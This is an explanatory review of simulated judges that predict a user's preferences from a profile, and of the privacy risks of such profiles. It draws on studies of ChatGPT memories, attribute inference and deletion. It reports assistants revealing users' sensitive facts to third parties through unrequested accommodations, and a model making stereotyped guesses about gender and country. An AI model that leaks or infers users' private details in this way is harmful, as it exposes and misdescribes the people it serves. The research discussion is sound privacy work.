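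Direct feedback can also train an assistant badly, as the mixed results from follow-up messages showed. A judge that makes random errors could train it better than a few angry comments, because the judge covers every kind of request. Replacing user feedback with a judge is therefore most justified when a developer has evidence that the judge's errors aren't all in the same direction.

### Checking verdicts against the user

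That evidence requires some direct feedback. The developer could occasionally show Ruth two answers, ask which she prefers, and compare her choice with the judge's verdict. A random sample of 100 of her 1,000 pairs would include about 70 from work and 30 from study. The "prefers short answers" judge would agree with her on all of the work pairs and none of the study pairs, but its overall accuracy of about 70% wouldn't show that difference.

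Her choices can also correct the training itself. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, developed a method for image generators that combines many machine labels with a few human ones:

corrected loss = average loss on all pairs with the judge's labels + average, over the checked pairs, of (loss with the user's label − loss with the judge's label)

The second term estimates how far the judge's labels distort the loss and corrects for it. If the user checks a random sample of the pairs, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss that the user's labels would have given for all the pairs, however bad the judge is. A bad judge still makes the estimate less reliable, because the estimate then depends heavily on the few pairs that the user checked.

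In Ruth's case, let 1 stand for the long answer and 0 for the short one. The judge labels every pair 0. The formula amounts to replacing the label of each checked pair with

judge's label + (all pairs / checked pairs) × (user's label − judge's label)

For a checked study pair this is 0 + (1,000/100) × (1 − 0) = 10. The 30 checked study pairs each count as 10 and the other 270 as 0, so the study pairs average 1, which is what Ruth wants. The work pairs stay at 0 because she and the judge agree on them. The assistant still has to recognise which requests are for study, or it will apply the correction to the wrong ones.

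The correction depends on choosing the checks at random. If the developer asked Ruth only during office hours, the sample would contain no study pairs, she would agree with the judge 100 times out of 100, and the correction would be zero. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have a similar weakness, because users decide when to give them. They are also too rare. At the 0.6% rate of Google's developers, 1,000 requests would bring six ratings. The developer also can't use Ruth's choices in the checks to train the judge, because Pham and colleagues' guarantee requires labels that the judge has not learned from.

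Pham and colleagues report that their method matched, and sometimes slightly exceeded, training on human labels alone. It is unclear whether it would work as well for one person's chat assistant, especially since a user may contradict her own earlier choice. Pooling checks from many users would be more practical and could correct a fault that judges share, such as overrating visible personalisation, but it might miss a false statement in one user's profile.

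*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows that pooling users' choices can help. Giving GPT-5.2 a list of criteria for using memories well raised its accuracy by only 1.5 points. The study's reward model did much better by learning from users' choices how much weight to give each criterion, even though the dataset had only 291 strong preferences.

In the same study, the reward model's accuracy was 83.7% on the half of the pairs where it was most confident and 88.8% on the most confident quarter. A developer who can ask users only a limited number of questions could accept the most confident verdicts and ask about the rest. But Ruth's mistaken judge would be just as confident about her study questions as about her work requests, so the developer should still ask users about some of the confident verdicts.

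Asking more often about doubtful pairs makes the sample non-uniform, so a plain average of the disagreements would be misleading. *Prediction-powered inference* combines a small set of human labels with many machine predictions, and most versions assume that earlier answers do not affect which items people label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to cases where they do, but it is meant to rank models for a whole population rather than to correct one user's judge.

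## What private information does building the profile expose?

Suppose Ruth also asks whether her blood-pressure tablets could be making her dizzy. She only wants an answer, but a model that builds her profile will read the message too. This creates three privacy risks. The developer may keep what she said for longer than she expected. A model may infer things she never said, such as her age. And the profile puts both in one short text, which is easier to copy and misuse than a year of conversations. These risks need different remedies. For example, deleting the message about the tablets would deal with the first, but a model could still infer her age from her other messages.

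### What the assistant keeps

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examined how accurate and how private ChatGPT's memories were. Its 80 participants, mostly from Europe and the United States, donated their ChatGPT histories, which they had obtained using their right of access under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Sixty-five participants had memories, with an average of about 32 each.

ChatGPT apparently saved 96% of these memories without being asked. The researchers searched the message before each one for phrases such as "remember" or "note that" and found one in only 4% of cases. The search may have missed some requests, because the terms listed in the paper are all English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, also searched for phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and found almost the same share,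 4.6%, among users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* then used GPT-4o to label the memories according to the GDPR's definitions of personal data and special-category data. Personal data is any information relating to an identifiable person. Special-category data is personal data with stricter legal protection, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. GPT-4o separately checked the memories for psychological content, meaning anything about what a person wants, feels, intends or believes.

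| What the memory contains | Share of memories | Share of people with memories |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Special-category data | 7% | 54% |
| Health data | about 4% | 35% |
| Psychological content | 52% | 97% |

OpenAI said in its documentation at the time that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. A small share of memories contained special-category data, but more than half of the people had at least one that did, most often about health.

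The figures for the two legal categories are rough. Two researchers labelled 100 memories and agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. Someone who answered "no" for every memory in a typical sample would have matched GPT-4o's labels about as often. The legal definition of personal data also covers almost any note in a named account, so the 28% probably includes only the more obvious cases, such as names. The labels for psychological content are more reliable, with 93% agreement.

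About three-quarters of the psychological memories recorded desires, which include preferences as well as goals. A judge needs some of this material, but the same memories also contained details such as a user's fear of failure in major career decisions, which a judge doesn't need when comparing two spreadsheet formulas.

A developer who builds a profile from the full history would also collect more than ChatGPT saved. In the conversations that produced memories, ChatGPT saved one after about one message in eleven. The researchers trained and prompted open-weight models to imitate it and had them write a memory for every message. The share of memories containing sensitive information rose only from 28% to between 32% and 35%, but there were many more memories.

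Users supply much of this material in passing. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to check 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users. The model flagged 34.5% of them as containing personal information, and the median user first disclosed some within the first 14% of their history. The largest categories were work and education (25% of the flagged messages), habits (19%) and mood or personality (12%), while age and gender together made up less than 2%. When sorting the messages, the model had instructions to treat whatever users asked about as their own situation unless they clearly said otherwise, so some of these details probably belong to other people.

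### What a model can infer

Even without what people say about themselves, their messages give a model a lot of information about them. Zaman and Garimella tested this on 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, whose ages, genders and countries they knew. They used Llama-3.3-70B to remove messages in which people identified themselves, for instance as a single mother or a 22-year-old student. The same model then predicted each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages. Zaman and Hoque studied the same people, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

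The paper reports F1 scores, which combine precision, the share of the model's guesses for a group that are right, with recall, the share of the group's members that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. The scores in the table are averages over the groups, weighted by size.

| What the model guessed | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional classifier | Llama-3.3-70B |
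|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Llama needed little text to infer country and gender. Among the people it got right, it needed a median of 5% of the history, the smallest portion tested, before its guess was correct and stayed correct. That is about 20 messages for a typical participant. For age it needed 70%, and it was hardly better than the conventional classifier.

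The result for country is less surprising because the filter left some clues in the chats. It removed statements such as "as an Indian", but other local clues remained, and messages in Portuguese made Brazilians easy to recognise. A model that builds a profile from ordinary chats would still have these clues, and Monteiro and colleagues note that redaction cannot fully prevent such inferences.

Many of Llama's guesses were wrong, and it made more errors for some groups than for others. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. Its accuracy on gender works out at about 76%, only ten points higher than if it had guessed that everyone was a man. It recognised 95% of the Indian users but only 53% of the Pakistani users, and often placed the remaining Pakistani users in the United States or Britain. It put none of the 59 people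 aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

Zaman and Garimella read 600 of Llama's explanations for its guesses and found four stereotypes. Llama associated technical questions with men, technical skill with Western countries, fluent English with Americans, and contemporary interests with young people. A model's explanation may not give the real reason for its guess, but these stereotypes are consistent with Llama's errors.

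The same step can therefore expose one user and misdescribe another. Ruth asks about spreadsheet formulas and sample variance, so a model might guess that she is a young man. If it guesses her age correctly, her profile contains something she chose not to mention, and if it's wrong, the judge may choose answers that suit somebody else. She can't prevent either by not talking about herself.

The guesses can also include special-category data. Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian participants. Llama inferred religion from the ChatGPT history with an F1 of 0.71, and voting preference with an F1 of 0.52. YouTube searches were better for religion (0.83) and Google searches were better for gender and income, while ChatGPT was best for age, education and voting. A developer who combines several sources might therefore learn more than from any one of them.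 Choi and colleagues, for example, built their profiles from searches, clicks and purchases.

### Everything in one short text

Even if a profile contains nothing new, it can make old information easier to misuse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agents Learn to Be You* that a condensed description is easier to inspect and pass on than details scattered over many conversations. To learn about Ruth's health, someone would have to search a year of invoices for one question about tablets, but could read her profile in under a minute.

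Zaman and Hoque tried to measure how condensing conversations into memories affects the health information they contain. They compared 179,057 conversations with 7,051 memory records, each holding what ChatGPT had saved from one conversation. Llama-3.3-70B gave each item a health category, where one applied, and a risk score from 1 (no personal health data) to 5 (for example, a patient number or a stigmatised condition). It treated any symptom as the user's own unless the message indicated otherwise, so the results for both conversations and memories probably include some relatives' illnesses.

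| Measure | Conversations | Memories |
|---|---|---|
| Has a health category | 21.3% | 41.1% |
| Has a risk score above 1 | 21.1% | 18.3% |
| Has a high or extreme risk score (4 or 5) | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The first row suggests memories are twice as likely as conversations to contain health information, but the second suggests they are slightly less likely. The two rows should agree, since a score of 1 means no personal health data. They agree for conversations, but about 1,600 memories have both a health category and a score of 1. Most of this gap comes from the mildest categories, especially age, gender or occupation given as background to a medical question. Llama may have put a note such as "is a 30-year-old teacher" in that category even when it had nothing to do with health.

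The two columns are the same for serious risks, so the paper's claim that memory amplifies the risk rests on its examples. In one, a question about temporary discomfort became a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Ruth's question could likewise become "suffers from dizziness", even though she felt dizzy only once. Another example combines a person's job, age and region with treatment for severe depression. The researchers changed the details to protect the user, but a real note like this could let a neighbour recognise the person.

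The percentages do not show how quickly someone could find the private information. There were 256 high-risk memories and more than 6,500 high-risk conversations, so a thief who copied only the memories would learn far fewer secrets in total and fewer about each person. But the thief would find them much faster, because people with memories had about nine records each, while the median participant had 75 conversations.

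Condensing also has a privacy benefit, because it removes the user's exact words. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, cite a test in which summarising the history cut the exact recovery of planted secret strings by 64% to 76%, with hardly any loss of personalisation. (This is a different group from the one that wrote profiles from Bluesky posts.) However, a random string is easy to leave out of a summary because it is no use to an assistant. A summary is likely to keep a useful private fact, such as "takes blood-pressure tablets".

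Leaving out names and ages does not make a profile anonymous. Xiang and colleagues generated conversations for 50 invented users and had GPT 5.4 condense each user's history into instructions for an assistant acting on that person's behalf. GPT 5.4 then checked which of the user's original traits the instructions reflected. Depending on the method, it found only 2% to 19% of the demographic facts, but 69% to 76% of the personality traits and 88% to 92% of the communication-style traits. Someone with other texts by the same person might recognise the style. The researchers had designed the conversations to reveal these traits, so real conversations would probably reveal fewer.

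They also tried rewriting each message in neutral language, without private details the task did not need, before adding it to the history. With the simplest method of condensing, the share of all traits that appeared in the text fell from 64% to 52%. The share fell from 92% to 67% for communication style, but only from 76% to 70% for personality. Ruth's questions still show what she worries about, even when neutral wording hides how she writes.

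### What a judge adds

None of these studies tested a judge, so we have to infer its effect on privacy from how it works. The most obvious difference is how often it uses the profile. With 64 candidate answers per request, Jin and colleagues' ranking method would process Ruth's profile 64,000 times for 1,000 requests. The repeated processing adds little risk if the judge runs on the same computers that already hold her conversations. If the judge is another company's model, the developer sends her profile to that company with every comparison, and copies may remain in its logs.

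Some methods send more than a profile, because a judge that works from example choices needs the user's actual requests in its prompt. If Ruth once chose between two answers about her tablets, that question could be in the prompt every time the judge compares invoice formulas. P-GenRM also uses the histories of similar users, so Ruth's past choices could help score answers for strangers.

Training a summariser to predict choices, as PLUS does, could also reward it for including sensitive facts. If people who take blood-pressure tablets tend to prefer cautious answers, mentioning the tablets would raise the reward. PLUS's reward has no term for the harm that mentioning them might do to the user.

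The profile can then affect the assistant. Jin and colleagues put the profile in the assistant's prompt during training, and a model can memorise parts of its training data. Even if the prompt omits the profile, the preference pairs reflect it, because it influenced which answers the judge chose. Li and colleagues show that an outsider can partly recover a hidden profile from a personalised assistant's choices, though they used invented histories and did not test judges. Deleting Ruth's profile therefore does not undo what the assistant learned from it.

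If a developer would otherwise pay people to read Ruth's conversations and rate the answers, a simulated judge can protect her privacy in one respect, because fewer people see the conversations. But checking whether the profile is right may still require human readers, as it did when annotators compared inferred attributes with WildChat conversations.

### Does a judge need to know who the user is?

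*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) defines data minimisation as limiting the collection of personal information to what a specified purpose requires. A simulated judge's purpose is only to predict which answer a user would choose, so it should need her preferences about answers more than facts about her life.

There is weak evidence that a simulated judge can do without identity facts in a user's profile. In Ryan and colleagues' tests, demographics did not help Llama 3.3 70B predict PRISM users' choices. The participants had supplied these facts themselves, so errors of inference do not explain the result. In P-GenRM's test with o3, a user's own statement of how an assistant should answer helped slightly. A more direct test would give the same judge each profile with and without identity facts.

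Some developers already leave identity out. Wang and colleagues' instructions forbid the model to infer demographics, and Jin and colleagues ask only for points about how the user wants an assistant to answer. A version of Ruth's profile along these lines might be:

> For formulas, translations and emails, give a brief answer that's ready to paste. To explain a concept, go step by step with worked numbers.

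This leaves out her job, her evening routine and the mistake about Polish, but it still leads the judge to the long answer about p-values. It would fail if she needed a one-line definition for a report, because it no longer includes her preference for short answers at work.

Ruth's tablets are a harder case. They are irrelevant to almost every comparison, so the profile should normally omit them. But if she asks what to buy for a cold, a judge without that information might choose an answer that recommends a decongestant, which can raise blood pressure. A preference about answers can also reveal a private fact. For example, "wants only halal recipes" strongly suggests the user's religion.

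The developer could store such facts separately and show the judge only the ones needed for each request, so that most of the profile could stay hidden in most comparisons. But a model that selects the facts could miss the tablets, and a judge that sees only part of the history may reject more correct answers, as in *PERSEVALBENCH*.

Another option is to remove personal details from the messages before using them to build the profile. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* tested a tool that turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. On 36 messages, two researchers judged that the answers remained equally useful in about nine out of ten cases. But this rewriting could remove evidence that a judge needs. Putting Ruth's question about sample variance in general terms might remove "Go slowly", which shows how she wants the answer.

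Withholding information seems to make assistants less personal. *Puda* (2026) found that sharing data that posed less privacy risk tended to produce less personalised results. In *LUNAR* (2026), the more personalised models tended to protect privacy less, although six models did well on both. Both studies tested assistants and used language models as judges. In *Puda*, the judge's scores correlated only moderately with the average of eight human raters. If that judge overvalues visible personal details, as other judges have, its scores will exaggerate what users lose when an assistant knows less about them.

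*Operationalizing Data Minimization* also describes an algorithm that looks for the least a user can disclose and still get a useful answer. A developer could apply this to a judge by removing one line of the profile at a time and keeping only the lines without which the judge predicts the user's choices less well. Ruth's ten choices would be too few for this test, and the line about her tablets might not matter in any of them. With choices pooled from many users, the developer could test whether a type of fact, such as age or occupation, improves predictions enough to justify collecting it. Those choices should come from the users themselves, because the same paper found weaknesses in how language models weigh privacy against usefulness.

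## Can users see, correct and limit the profile?

Ruth has to find the line about her blood-pressure tablets before she can object to it. Some assistants have a page that lists their stored memories, and she can also ask the assistant what it remembers. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested how much each method reveals. It studied consumer assistants, not simulated judges, but a developer could write a judge's profile from the same material.

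### What the memory page leaves out

The researchers invented two people and gave them 83 kinds of personal attribute, from diet to bank details. They chose unusual values for the attributes so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. In June and July 2026, they opened free accounts with five assistants and ran conversations in which the attributes came up in passing. They then deleted the conversations but kept the stored memories. They looked for the attributes by reading the memory page, asking "What do you remember about me?", and asking about each attribute by name.

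The table shows how many of the 83 attributes turned up at least once, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Where the attribute turned up | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory page | 33 | 0 | 21 |
| Answer to the general question | 26 | 14 | 5 |
| Answer to a question about that attribute | 59 | 25 | 21 |
| Any of these | 67 | 28 | 26 |

The memory pages omitted about half of the attributes found for ChatGPT, five of the 26 found for Claude and all of those found for Gemini. Across all five assistants, including Copilot and Replika, the memory page listed about half as many attributes as the specific questions revealed. The paper's abstract gives a smaller average gap, around 20%, because it measures the gap as a share of all 83 attributes.

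Users can also add to the memory by accident. In a second round, the researchers pasted in texts, such as emails, containing phrases like "remember this". The number of attributes found rose from 26 to 39 for Claude and from 28 to 37 for Gemini. If Ruth pastes in a supplier's email that begins "Please remember", her assistant may treat this as her own request.

### What an answer proves

A correct answer with an unusual value is good evidence that the assistant can still use something from the deleted conversations, but it does not show where the information is. The assistant may have a hidden store, or the deletion may not have taken full effect. A correct answer is weaker evidence for attributes with few possible values, such as gender, because a model could guess them.

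Gemini's results suggest that the time since deletion matters. After the researchers deleted the conversations, 10.3% of its answers to specific questions were correct. In a later test they meant to delete the stored memories too, but Gemini's option for this was unavailable, so they could only repeat the procedure for deleting conversations. This time they waited 48 hours, and none of the answers was correct.

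If an assistant says it doesn't remember something, that doesn't prove the information is gone. ChatGPT gave the correct value in only 35.0% of its answers to specific questions, although it did so at least once for 71% of the attributes. A user who asked only once could easily conclude that it had forgotten. Copilot said it had no birth date for one user, then revealed the date in response to another kind of request.

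### What the settings do

OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact from ChatGPT to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared it. It also tells them to remove the fact from the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Deletion can take time, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Turning off saved memory does not delete what ChatGPT has already saved.

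ChatGPT updates its newer memory summary automatically and users can edit it, according to the technology site Thurrott. This is close to a readable profile, but AI Toolbox, a software vendor, cites OpenAI as saying that the summary may omit details that the memory feature can use. Some people also want more exact control than a summary gives them. In a forum thread titled *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user objected to replacing the old list because they had used it to configure ChatGPT.

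A separate setting, "Improve the model for everyone", controls whether OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models. Users can turn it off, and OpenAI does not train on data from its business and education customers by default. For Ruth, this setting matters as much as the memory controls, because a developer could train on her old chats even if her assistant had no memory.

Jarin and colleagues also tested what remained after they deleted both conversations and memories. ChatGPT still gave the correct value in 26.7% of its answers to specific questions, not much less than the 35.0% before its memories were deleted. Claude's rate fell from 10.1% to 0.6%. The researchers describe deleting ChatGPT's chats and saved memories, but not data in the other places on OpenAI's list, which may explain part of the difference between the two systems. The test used only two invented users,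 so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the results give Ruth little reason to assume that pressing "delete all" is enough.

### Which conclusions people reject

People mind some inferences much more than others. In a study by Monteiro and colleagues, 18 Americans reviewed conclusions drawn from their own ChatGPT histories and were more curious than upset. They rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average and considered 166 of the 215 conclusions accurate. The participants knew AI well and most used it daily, so other users might be less comfortable. They also picked half of the conclusions themselves because these stood out, so the share of accurate conclusions may be different for a whole profile.

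Some of the conclusions participants rejected were wrong. The tool treated a detail in a pasted job description as a fact about one participant, and another's single request as a habit. But participants also rejected accurate conclusions. They thought 23 of these were of little use to the system, and 15 made them uncomfortable, including some about unpublished research and gender identity. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

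Participants were less comfortable with intrusive conclusions when they were also surprising. They rated their comfort at 3.17 when an intrusive conclusion was expected and 1.74 when it was surprising. Ruth might accept that her assistant remembers a question about her tablets, but be alarmed if it worked out her age from her spreadsheet formulas.

Comfort also depended on who would use the conclusion. It averaged 3.75 for the assistant's provider using it to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. The study did not cover training or simulated judges. A judge run by the provider resembles the provider's use in the study, but people might object if the provider sent their profiles to another company's model.

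The participants wanted to correct false conclusions. One wished she could reply, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." When a conclusion was accurate, some preferred to limit who could use it or to have it expire when the task was over. Participants also used the messages behind each conclusion to decide what to do with it. If Ruth saw "is learning Polish" next to her request to translate a delivery note, she would know at once what had gone wrong.

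### Can users avoid giving clues?

People are not good at predicting what a model can infer from text, which makes it harder for them to keep unwanted information out of a profile and makes being able to correct it more important. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults four short texts each, written by a model to resemble online comments. Each text allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes, such as occupation or place of birth. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute, and recognised the right one 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random ratings. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%), and frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

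The participants then learned which attribute the text revealed and tried to hide it by rewriting the text. A model could no longer infer the attribute from 28% of their rewrites, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's and at most 24% of those from a tool designed to remove explicit personal details. In one text about how an MBA had opened doors, a participant hid the writer's education by replacing "MBA" with "my degree". Another removed only the word "career-wise", which left "MBA" in the text.

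Rewriting in general terms worked more often than paraphrasing, but few people would rewrite every message this way. The participants were also working on texts that weren't their own, so they may have tried less hard than they would have with their own secrets. But they were told what to hide, whereas Ruth would first have to notice that someone could infer something about her health from a request for low-salt recipes.

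### Profiles that show in what an assistant does

People who have no access to a profile can still learn about it from what the assistant does. For example, one assistant was asked for lesser-known places in Iceland and favoured spots that were good for photographs, which revealed that the user liked travel photography.

Li and colleagues measured how much an outsider could learn in this way from ordinary requests. On benchmarks with invented users, their method scored 0.619 on a scale where 1 means recovering everything without false claims. The best of seven earlier methods scored 0.100. They also tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. For each service, they used 20 facts they knew it had retained, and they recovered about half within three requests. The result does not show what share of everything in a user's memory an outsider could learn, because they tested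 only facts that the services had kept.

Defences reduced the recovery of profile information but did not eliminate it. The strongest defence lowered the benchmark score to 0.187 by withholding choices that depended too visibly on the profile. This also made the assistant less useful, because choices that reveal a user's preference often help satisfy it.

Telling a model to be discreet has a similar limit. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants a memory that included a sensitive fact and had them write to third parties about matters, such as hotels and dinners, that did not require it. Another model read each reply and made up to three guesses about the writer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of five replies revealed the fact, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. The figures for guesses exclude cases where the model also guessed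 correctly without the sensitive memory.

| Model | Stated, ordinary instructions | Stated, told not to overshare | Guessed, ordinary instructions | Guessed, told not to overshare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 26.1 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 16.3 |

Most of the clues were accommodations nobody had asked for. If Ruth's assistant requests a low-salt meal for a work dinner, the organiser may guess that she has high blood pressure. The test used invented users and a model as the recipient, so the rates for human recipients could be quite different.

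The study also shows a limit to editing a profile. When Huang and colleagues removed the names of the conditions from the memories but kept details such as insulin supplies, GPT-6.1 Sol's leakage hardly changed. With the privacy instruction, leakage on the first guess went from 21.0% to 20.6%. Deleting "has high blood pressure" from Ruth's profile would therefore do little to hide her condition if "takes blood-pressure tablets" stayed.

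A simulated judge might make this problem worse, because judges often overvalue visible personal details. If a judge rewarded the low-salt request, the assistant could learn to add such requests more often. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

### Rights under EU law

EU law gives people rights over a profile even if a provider's settings do not show it. Article 4 of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including preferences, interests and behaviour. A profile that a judge uses to predict Ruth's choices fits this definition. Three of the rights are especially relevant:

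- **Access** (Article 15): Ruth can ask for a copy of her personal data, and for information about why the company uses it, who receives it and how long the company plans to keep it.
- **Rectification** (Article 16): she can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. The first would deal with "is learning Polish", and the second would let her add "at work" to "prefers brief answers".
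- **Erasure** (Article 17): she can have data deleted in certain cases, for example when the company no longer needs it, or when she withdraws her consent and the company has no other legal basis. There are exceptions, such as legal obligations to keep the data.

Article 9 prohibits processing special-category data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A company's ordinary interest in improving its product isn't one of the exceptions.

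This protection also covers some data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. In case C-184/20, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required public officials' declarations of private interests to appear online. The declarations could name a spouse or partner. As the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran explains, the Court found that such a name could reveal someone's sexual orientation through "comparison or deduction" and was therefore special-category data. Matheson, in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, reads the ruling as covering any personal data that may indirectly reveal sensitive information.

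On that reading, a developer could not avoid Article 9 by storing "wants only halal recipes" instead of the user's religion. But the case was about names on a public website, not a language model's guesses, and its implications for weaker clues are less clear. Almost any long chat history contains something from which a model could infer a health problem. If all such clues counted as special-category data, developers would need an exception such as explicit consent before using the history at all.

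### Erasure after training

Suppose Ruth asks a developer to erase her data after it has trained an assistant on 1,000 of her preference pairs. Deleting her profile and the pairs keeps them out of future training, but doesn't remove what the assistant has already learned from them. The UK's data protection regulator warns in draft guidance, quoted by Jarin and colleagues, that correction or erasure "may not be possible without retraining the model".

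How much this matters depends on whether Ruth has her own set of weights or shares a model with other users. The developer could delete a separate set. In a model trained on thousands of users, her pairs would probably have little effect on the general style of the answers, though the model might still have memorised a phrase from her profile. The developer could leave her data out of the next version, but would be unlikely to retrain the current one for each request. Ruth would also find it hard to check the result, because, as Huang and colleagues show, an assistant can avoid mentioning a fact and still act on it.

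A deleted entry can also come back. If the developer removes "is learning Polish" but keeps the delivery note, the next model that reads the history may make the same mistake. A note that Ruth isn't learning Polish would prevent this. That works for a harmless error, but an instruction never to use her blood pressure would preserve the fact she wanted to erase. In that case the developer has to delete the original messages about her tablets as well as the profile entry.

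### Is a readable profile worth the work?

Monteiro and colleagues argue that better control could improve both privacy and personalisation, since many of the conclusions people disliked were also wrong or out of date. Users can correct such conclusions if the judge uses a readable profile. Some judges instead use a vector of numbers, which users can't interpret, or a list of past choices, which contains no statements to correct.

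Approving every inferred attribute would be a lot of work for users. In the MirageBench pilot, GPT-5.5's memory grew to 125 inferred attributes in eight rounds, so a user would have to make about 16 decisions per round. Google's developers hardly ever rated answers, even though it took only a button press. Asking users to set general rules instead would reduce the effort, but Monteiro and colleagues point out that such rules lose the context of each request. Someone who blocks all health information may still want the assistant to consider the tablets she takes when she asks about cold medicine.

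Reading a profile is also a poor way to find some errors. Ruth might approve the damaging line "prefers brief answers" because it is true of her working day.

A developer could therefore do most of the checking before asking Ruth. A trained classifier could flag statements that the history does not support, and temporary facts could expire by default. The developer could then ask her only about the lines whose removal changes many of the judge's verdicts. To check the line "prefers brief answers", the developer could show her a short and a long explanation of p-values and ask which she wants. She would probably find that easier than deciding whether the line describes her.
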